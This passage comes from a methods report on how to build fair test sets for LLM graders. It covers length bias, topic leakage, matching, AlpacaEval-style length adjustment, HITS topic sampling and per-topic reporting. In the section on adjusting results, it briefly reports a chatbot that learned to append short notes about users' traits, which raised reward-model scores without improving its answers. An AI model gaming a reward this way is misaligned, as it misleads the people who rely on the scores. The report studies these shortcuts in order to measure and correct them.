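| Llama 3.2 3B | 26.7% | 24.2% | 45.0% |
| BGE-large | 34.4% | 34.7% | 45.8% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 42.7% | 40.4% | 63.4% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 43.5% | 33.2% | 58.0% |
| ModernBERT | 61.8% | 45.6% | 73.3% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 58.8% | 49.2% | 57.3% |
| Six surface features only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

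Pruning improved results by a statistically significant amount for five of the nine models, the first five in the table. Random deletion did not help these five, so the gain depended on which pairs pruning removed. Two of the five still scored below 50%.

The last row shows that even a weak signal can mislead a classifier. After pruning, the six features barely separated true from false answers in TruthfulQA, but the classifier trained on them still got all 131 reversed pairs wrong. Pruning greatly weakened the pattern without changing its direction, and the test pairs were extreme enough for a slight preference to decide every case.

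The researchers also wrote 131 ordinary pairs, telling the model not to think about style. Pruning didn't significantly change any of the nine models' scores on these pairs, though seven did slightly worse. Their average fell from 62.9% to 60.6%. Training on 476 randomly chosen pairs gave 61.4%, so most of the drop probably came from having less training data.

### Adjusting the results

A developer can leave the dataset alone and estimate what the results would have been with answers of equal length. AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an LLM grader compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model, does this with a regression. Zhu, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning*, give the formula for its simplest version. The probability that model $m$ beats baseline $b$ on a question is

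$$P(m \text{ wins}) = \operatorname{logistic}\!\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi \tanh\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\right),$$

where $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two answers and $s$ is the standard deviation of the length differences. The logistic function turns any number into a probability, and $\theta_m - \theta_b$ is the difference in ability. The coefficient $\phi$ measures the effect of length, and the tanh function keeps that effect from growing without limit when one answer is extremely long.

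After fitting the formula to the grader's verdicts, the software sets the length term to zero and reports the resulting win rate. For example, suppose the ability difference is 0.2 and $\phi$ is 0.8. When the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, its chance of winning is 69% with the length term and 55% without it.

The method needs questions on which the two models' answers are about equally long, or on which each model sometimes gives the longer answer. If one model's answer is always one to three standard deviations longer, the tanh term stays between 0.76 and 1. The length effect is then almost constant, so the regression can hardly separate it from a difference in ability.

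The adjustment also doesn't correct for tricks that add few words. In early experiments by Zhu and colleagues, a chatbot learned to end its answers with a short note mentioning the user's personal traits. The note raised the reward model's scores considerably but improved the answers little. Removing the effect of length would leave most of that increase in score.

For a grader test set, the useful comparison is between the grader and people. *Skewed Score*, a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, models scores or preferences using properties of the grader, such as whether it is a person or a language model, and properties of the answer, such as its length or which model wrote it. A simple model of this kind for accept-or-reject verdicts is

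$$\ln\frac{P(\text{accept})}{1-P(\text{accept})} = \alpha + \gamma G + \lambda L + \delta\, G L,$$

where $G$ is 1 for the LLM grader and 0 for people, and $L$ is 1 for answers longer than 155 words and 0 for the rest. The coefficient $\lambda$ describes how much more readily people accept long answers. The coefficient $\delta$ describes how much further the grader goes.

In the earlier example of a grader with 85% accuracy, people accepted 139 of the 200 long answers and 61 of the 200 short ones, so their odds of accepting a long answer were 5.2 times their odds of accepting a short one. The grader accepted 155 long answers and 45 short ones, so its odds ratio was 11.9. This is about 2.3 times the human ratio, so $\delta$ is ln 2.3, or 0.83.

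*Skewed Score* uses Bayesian estimation, which gives a range of plausible values. If we treat all the judgments as independent and start with no strong assumptions, the plausible range for the 2.3 is about 1.2 to 4.3. The model does not remove people's own preference for length, which is right if they accept long answers for being complete but wrong if the length itself impresses them.

### When the longer answer is better

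All five remedies face the objection that long answers are often better because they cover more, so removing the length gap can also remove a real difference in quality. *A Fixed-Budget, Cluster-Aware Standard for LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chacón Sartori and García, 2026) shows how hard it is to tell whether a longer answer scores higher because it covers more or only because it is longer. It compares two ways of choosing passages from scientific papers for a language model to use in its answers. One method, GADMEC, searches for a varied set of passages that covers every part of the question. The other takes the passages most similar to the question.

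Both methods could select up to 2,000 tokens of text, and no answer could exceed 300 tokens. Claude Opus 4.7 then judged which answer was better for each of 200 computer science questions and 200 materials science questions. The table shows how often it preferred GADMEC's answer, not counting ties, for all pairs and for pairs of increasingly similar length.

| Largest length difference allowed (characters) | Computer science | Materials science |
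|---|---|---|
| No limit | 57.4% | 58.9% |
| 400 | 53.3% | 56.3% |
| 200 | 50.0% | 56.1% |
| 100 | 50.9% | 58.7% |
| 50 | 44.8% | 54.8% |

At the 200-character limit the researchers had set in advance, GADMEC's advantage disappears in computer science and shrinks slightly in materials science. The 95% intervals are wide, from 39.8% to 60.4% in computer science and from 46.4% to 65.2% in materials science, so the data are compatible with a real advantage in both fields or in neither.

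Even a clear drop would have two possible explanations. The grader may have rewarded GADMEC's longer answers for their length. Or GADMEC may have found better passages, which led the model to write longer answers, and matching then discarded the questions where GADMEC helped most. Chacón Sartori and García raise the second possibility for materials science, where GADMEC's answer was longer in 63 of the matched pairs and shorter in 44.

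The same thing can happen in a grader test set. Suppose 50 of the 72 unacceptable answers under 100 words fail because they leave out a necessary step. Matching keeps only 17 of the 72, and about 12 of those would have a missing step. That is too few to show much about whether a grader detects omissions, and graders that resist padding may be weak at detecting them.

A developer can answer this objection by reporting scores on both the original and the matched sets. The grader in the earlier example scores 85% on the original 400 answers and about 78.5% on the matched ones. The first figure estimates its accuracy in use, if real answers have the same length gap, and the second estimates its accuracy when length gives no help.

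Omissions then need a separate test. The developer can replace a necessary step in a complete answer with a true but irrelevant sentence of the same length. Only the original answer is acceptable.

### How far balancing can go

Balancing length leaves other cues in place, and developers can only balance features that someone has thought of. Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge that a low AUC in their audit is evidence only against leakage that their six features can capture, and that cues involving the question could remain. Ravuru and Srivastava, for example, found that a response's length relative to its prompt still predicted the label in a subset of *RewardBench 2* that they describe as length-neutral.

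Adding more features to the list soon becomes impractical. Six yes-or-no features have 64 combinations, so 400 answers would provide only about six answers per combination. Every additional feature that helps predict the label also raises $A$ in the matching formula, which lowers the share of answers a developer can keep.

Some features shouldn't be balanced. Many questions in TruthfulQA ask about something that isn't true, so the correct answer naturally begins with "No". Removing that pattern would leave fewer of the questions people actually ask. Balancing any feature also means discarding answers, so a developer should start with the features that changed a grader's verdicts in editing tests.

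## How can topics be widened and data split fairly?

A developer can stop topic from predicting the label by collecting equal numbers of acceptable and unacceptable answers in each of many topics. Suppose the 400 answers cover 40 topics instead of five, with five acceptable and five unacceptable answers in each. A program that uses only the topic is right 50% of the time. If the correlation between answers in the same topic is still 0.1, the design effect falls from 8.9 to 1.9. The 400 answers carry as much information as about 211 independent ones, up from 45, and the margin of error for a grader with 80% accuracy shrinks from 12 percentage points to about 5.

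Building and using such a set takes six steps:

1. List the topics that people will ask about when the grader is in use.
2. Set a quota of questions for each topic.
3. Collect both acceptable and unacceptable answers for every topic and, where possible, for every question.
4. Remove near-duplicates.
5. When testing a trained grader, keep whole topics out of its training data.
6. Report accuracy by topic, with a clustered interval for the total.

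### Setting quotas

In *HelpBench*, Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues (2026) used quotas to build a test of how well language models advise people on digital privacy, safety and security. They started from three million Reddit posts that earlier work had sorted into nine topics, such as scams, harassment and lost accounts. They drew 100 posts at random from each topic, and two researchers chose the usable ones, aiming for 50 questions per topic.

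Each topic also had to include at least ten short, ten medium and ten long questions. At least ten questions had to mention precautions the person had already taken, and at least ten had to mention none. At least ten had to ask for help understanding something, and at least ten for advice on what to do. These minimums add up to 70, but one question can count towards several of them. Requiring ten questions for every combination of the three properties would have taken 120 per topic, or 1,080 in all.

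Random sampling alone would have left some subjects with few questions. In the privacy topic, for example, many more posts were about common software such as VPNs than about specialist tools such as Tor. The researchers took several questions from the large subtopics and added some from the small ones.

*HelpBench* selects questions rather than labelled answers, and experts scored only one model response per question, to check the automatic grader. Equal numbers of questions per topic would not give equal shares of good answers, because average scores across 18 models ranged from 77% on moderation tools to 88% on scams. A grader test set therefore needs quotas for labels as well as for questions.

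### Getting both labels for each question

A topic can have five acceptable and five unacceptable answers and still contain a shortcut. If the acceptable ones all answer easy questions and the unacceptable ones all answer hard questions, a grader can do well by judging the question's difficulty. It is safer to use five questions per topic, each with one acceptable and one unacceptable answer.

*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) describes a dataset built along these lines from maths solutions whose steps people had already marked. The researchers labelled a solution correct if its final answer was right and no step was wrong, and incorrect if its final answer was wrong and at least one step was wrong. They kept only the 5,176 problems that had both a correct and an incorrect solution of manageable length. They drew 3,200 of these problems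 and split them into training, validation and test sets, with no problem in more than one set.

They also discarded mixed cases, such as solutions that reach the right answer through a faulty step. This makes the labels more reliable but removes some of the hardest solutions to grade.

### Matching length within each topic

Matching the lengths of acceptable and unacceptable answers across the whole set can still leave length differences within topics. Suppose that in 20 of the 40 topics the median acceptable answer has 200 words and the median unacceptable one has 120, while in the other 20 topics these figures are reversed. The two labels have identical length distributions overall, so a developer who checks only the whole set finds nothing to fix.

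| What the program knows | Accuracy, lengths matched over the whole set | Accuracy, lengths matched within each topic |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | 50% | 50% |
| Length | 50% | 50% |
| Topic and length | 69.5% | 50% |

The program in the last row accepts answers over 155 words in the first 20 topics and answers under 155 words in the others. A trained grader could learn the same rule and might apply it to new topics if, for example, good answers were longer in all the practical topics and shorter in all the factual ones.

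*RAG-RewardBench* (2024), which tests reward models on answers based on retrieved documents, may contain gaps of this sort. The paper found no significant length difference between preferred and rejected responses overall, and concluded that length bias would not affect its results. But among four of its question sources, preferred responses are longer on average in some and shorter in others.

| Source of questions | Pairs | Preferred response (tokens) | Rejected response (tokens) |
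|---|---|---|---|
| MultiFieldQA | 78 | 223 | 249 |
| NQ | 17 | 192 | 223 |
| ExpertQA | 57 | 423 | 484 |
| BioASQ | 15 | 370 | 317 |

With only 15 pairs, the reversal in BioASQ could easily be chance. But in the other three sources the rejected responses are 12% to 16% longer, which is not visible in an overall comparison.

Other surface features also vary by subset. When Ravuru and Srivastava searched *RewardBench 2* for patterns that predict the label, the strongest was an apologetic refusal in the safety subset and formatted headings in the factuality subset. In a subset on following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate patterns reliably predicted the label. A developer should therefore run the surface-feature baselines within each topic, or within groups of related topics if each topic has only ten answers.

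The developer can match length within topics by sampling many answers to each question and keeping the acceptable and unacceptable answers closest in length. *J4R* (2025) did this for ReasoningJudgeBench, a set of 1,483 pairs for testing graders. For most questions, GPT-4o wrote 20 responses, and the researchers kept the pair of one correct and one incorrect response closest in length.

Even small remaining differences in length can help a pairwise grader if the acceptable answer is usually the longer one or usually the shorter one. With five pairs per topic, the acceptable answer should be longer in two or three.

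### Removing repeats and holding out topics

The developer should remove near-duplicates before splitting the data, but software that compares wording will miss some of them. Meiklejohn and colleagues rephrased every Reddit question to protect its author's privacy and checked that the meaning stayed the same. On average, the overlap in three-word sequences between the two versions was only 0.04. If a dataset contained both versions, a filter based on shared phrases would probably keep both. Comparing meaning works better, and a person should check the closest matches. Answers copied from a common source should also go on the same side of the split.

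A topic-disjoint split then puts all the answers on a topic in either training or testing. If 30 topics go into training and ten into testing, the test has only 100 answers and a margin of error of about 11 points. Rotation uses the data better because every answer is judged by a grader trained without its topic. The developer divides the 40 topics into five groups of eight, trains five graders, each with a different group left out, and tests each grader on its left-out group. The combined accuracy describes the training method rather than any one of the five graders.

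When every topic has equal numbers of acceptable and unacceptable answers, a random split lets a program infer test labels from the training labels. Suppose each topic has five answers of each kind, and the developer sets aside two at random for testing. If both have the same label, say acceptable, the training set keeps three acceptable and five unacceptable answers, so a program that guesses the topic's more common label gets both test answers wrong. If the two have different labels, the training answers are tied and the program gets half right on average. Overall it scores 28%, and a program that made the opposite guesses would score 72%. If the developer holds out whole topics instead, both programs score 50%, because they have no training labels from the test topics.

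### When different topics share vocabulary

Two topics can have different names and still share much of their content. If a split puts restaurants in the training data and cooking in the test data, for example, a model can use food words it learned from the first on the second. Sawatphol, Udomcharoenchaikit and Nutanong (2024) call this topic leakage in *Addressing Topic Leakage in Cross-Topic Evaluation for Authorship Verification*.

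One study of software that decides whether two texts have the same author used fan fiction on about 4,000 topics, with each original story counted as a topic. In random selections of 70 topics, the most similar pairs of training and test topics included two X-Men series, with a similarity of 0.971 (1 means identical), and two topics from Star Wars.

Their remedy, Heterogeneity-Informed Topic Sampling (HITS), selects topics that differ from one another.

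1. A language model turns each text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and the software averages these lists within each topic.
2. The software starts with the topic that is least similar, on average, to all the others.
3. It gives every remaining topic $i$ a leakage score, $l_i = \operatorname{mean}(S_i) \times \max(S_i)$, where $S_i$ holds the topic's similarities to the topics already chosen.
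4. It adds the topic with the lowest score, recalculates the scores, and continues until it has enough topics. It discards the rest.

The maximum penalizes a topic that closely resembles just one other. Suppose a candidate has similarities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8 to the three topics chosen so far. Its mean is 0.4 and its score is 0.32. A candidate with a similarity of 0.45 to all three has a higher mean but a lower score, 0.20, so HITS selects it over the first.

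Sawatphol and colleagues compared a HITS selection of 70 topics with five random selections of the same size, using a topic-disjoint split each time. One model was designed to cheat by ignoring the most frequent words, such as "the" and "and", and comparing the texts by the remaining words, which mostly reflect topic. Each score below is the average of four accuracy measures.

| Model | Random topics | HITS topics |
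|---|---|---|
| Character sequences | 0.927 | 0.926 |
| Text compression | 0.926 | 0.913 |
| LUAR (neural network) | 0.889 | 0.887 |
| Topic words only | 0.874 | 0.852 |
| O2D2 (neural network) | 0.671 | 0.648 |

The topic-word model lost 0.022. Only O2D2 lost more, but its results varied too much between test sets for the drop to be significant. The ranking of the five models was also more stable with HITS. The average rank correlation between test sets was 0.92, compared with 0.81 to 0.89 for the random selections.

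These effects are modest, and a model built to rely on topic still scored 0.852 after the remedy. Some leakage may remain, since the closest pair of training and test topics still had a similarity of 0.872. The model may also not need familiar topics, because it compares the two texts with each other. If one author's texts tend to share subject matter, the model can use that overlap even on topics absent from its training data. Similarly, a topic-disjoint split doesn't remove a length gap that exists in every topic.

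HITS suits collections with far more topics than the developer needs. A developer with 40 topics has too few to discard many, but can put similar ones on the same side of the split, such as tax with personal finance and medicine with nutrition. Sawatphol and colleagues tried a version that merged similar topics instead of discarding them. The rankings were slightly less stable (0.890 against 0.915), but that seems worth accepting to keep the data.

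### Moving a grader to another dataset

*S-GRADES* (Seuti and Ray Choudhury, 2026) provides some evidence on how graders handle unfamiliar material. It combines 14 datasets of student work, from essays to short answers in chemistry and computer science. In one experiment, a grader marked work from one dataset with five marked examples from another in its prompt. The table shows the change in quadratic weighted kappa, a chance-corrected measure of agreement that penalizes a two-mark error four times as heavily as a one-mark error.

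| Source of the examples | Work to mark | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | Other essays | −5.3% | +9.4% | −96.2% |
| Short science answers | Short English writing tasks | −13.4% | −9.0% | −17.0% |
| Short English writing tasks | Essays | −2.8% | +12.5% | −95.5% |
| Essays | Short answers | −13.2% | −75.5% | −47.2% |

The largest of these changes are far too big to be explained by which examples happened to be chosen. When Seuti and Ray Choudhury drew different examples from the same essay dataset, the standard deviation of kappa was about 0.01 or less for all three models.

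Topic is only one possible cause of the drop, since the datasets also differ in length, marking criteria and scale. One essay set uses marks from 0 to 6, while another contains eight groups of essays with scales ranging from 0–3 to 0–60. Llama's agreement may have dropped so sharply because the examples suggested the wrong scale. The experiment shows that good agreement on one grading dataset is a poor predictor of agreement on another. It can't show how much agreement a trained grader would lose on new topics, because it moved five prompt examples between datasets rather than a trained grader.

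### Reporting accuracy by topic

Ten answers are too few to measure accuracy in one topic precisely. They are enough to detect a complete failure, but for anything finer the developer should group the 40 topics into, say, eight fields of 50 answers each. The clustered interval for the total is much more trustworthy with 40 topics than with five, and its multiplier from the t distribution falls from 2.78 to 2.02, close to the usual 1.96.

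Reporting results separately for each topic matters even more when topics differ in size. *Focusing on Students, not Machines* (2025) combines seven datasets of short student answers but reports results for each one separately, because the larger datasets would dominate an average. *VL-RewardBench* (2024), a test for graders that handle images and text, has 749 pairs about invented details, 318 about reasoning and 183 general ones. Its developers recommend averaging the accuracies of the three categories. A grader that scored 80% on the first category and 50% on the other two would get 68% over all pairs but 60% by this method. On ReasoningJudgeBench, the best grader, o1, scored 73% overall, but 90% on mathematics and 58% on everyday reasoning.

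To estimate accuracy on real questions, the developer can weight each topic by its share of those questions, but this makes the estimate less precise. If five of the 40 topics account for half of the real questions, the margin of error grows from about 5 points to about 8.

### What a balanced set costs

Labelling is usually the most work. Suppose there are 40 topics, eight at each of the original set's five rates of acceptable answers: 90%, 80%, 50%, 20% and 10%. Finding five acceptable answers in a topic where only 10% qualify means labelling about 50. Across all 40 topics, the developer would have to label about 1,300 answers to keep 400, and more to match the answers by length.

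Expert labels make this expensive. For *HelpBench*, one specialist drafted the scoring criteria for each question and a second checked them, often after further research. About 14% of the models' responses scored below 65%, so if that were the cutoff for "unacceptable", experts would have to score about 36 responses to find five that fell below it. An LLM grader could pick out likely failures, but the set would then lack the bad answers that this grader rates as good.

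On easy topics, developers can write the unacceptable answers instead. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o do this for their padding test. GPT-4o also expanded the known correct answers into short explanations, so a grader can't infer the label from who wrote the answer. But real failures on easy topics may be vague or miss the point of the question, while planted errors are more like a reversed cause or an invented fact. A trained grader might also learn to recognise how GPT-4o plants errors. Developers should therefore plant errors in hard topics as well as easy ones, and report accuracy on natural and planted errors separately.

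Balanced labels also differ from those in use. Suppose a grader is right about 90% of acceptable answers and 70% of unacceptable ones, which gives 80% on the balanced set. If a share $p$ of real answers is acceptable, its accuracy in use is

$$0.9p + 0.7(1-p).$$

That is 88% for cooking, where $p$ is 0.9, and 72% for medicine, where $p$ is 0.1. Accuracy understates the practical difference. In the balanced set, 75% of the answers the grader accepts are acceptable, but in medicine only 25% are. The developer can make this correction for any topic if the report gives accuracy for each label. The correction assumes that the grader makes errors at the same rate on real answers as on the selected ones, which may not hold if many of the unacceptable answers are artificial.

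### Has anyone fixed both problems?

No developers of a published grader dataset seem to have measured and then repaired both a length gap and a link between topic and label. Several datasets deal with part of the problem. *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang and colleagues) is fairly even across categories, with roughly 200 to 400 samples in each, but its rejected responses are short more often than its preferred ones are. *Autorubric* (2026) includes a set of 100 labelled conversations that covers more than 35 topics but has fewer than three conversations per topic on average.

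*CompOrca* (2026) reports both topic clustering and length differences in a collection of 4.2 million training examples, which language models labelled by whether the response complied with the request. Noncompliant responses made up 2.06% of one source and 0.14% of another. They averaged 216 characters, compared with 504 for compliant responses. According to the paper, deleting the noncompliant examples would change both the mix of tasks and the typical lengths. A grader test set drawn from this collection without balancing would let graders use both topic and length as shortcuts.

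Even when the answers are balanced, a grader can sometimes predict the grade from the length and topic of the rubric's criteria. In the medical and research rubrics that Bagaria and colleagues studied, the criteria that responses failed were longer on average than the ones they met, and the main themes of the two groups hardly overlapped. The researchers looked for themes in each group separately, which may make the themes seem more different than they are.

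ReasoningJudgeBench comes closest to fixing these problems. Each question has a correct and an incorrect response of similar length, and the questions come from a wider range of sources than those in *JudgeBench*, including one that covers 285 disciplines. Pairing the responses this way meant dropping every question that the model always got right or always got wrong. On recent competition mathematics, GPT-4o produced only 15 usable pairs, so the researchers added responses from GPT-4.1 mini.
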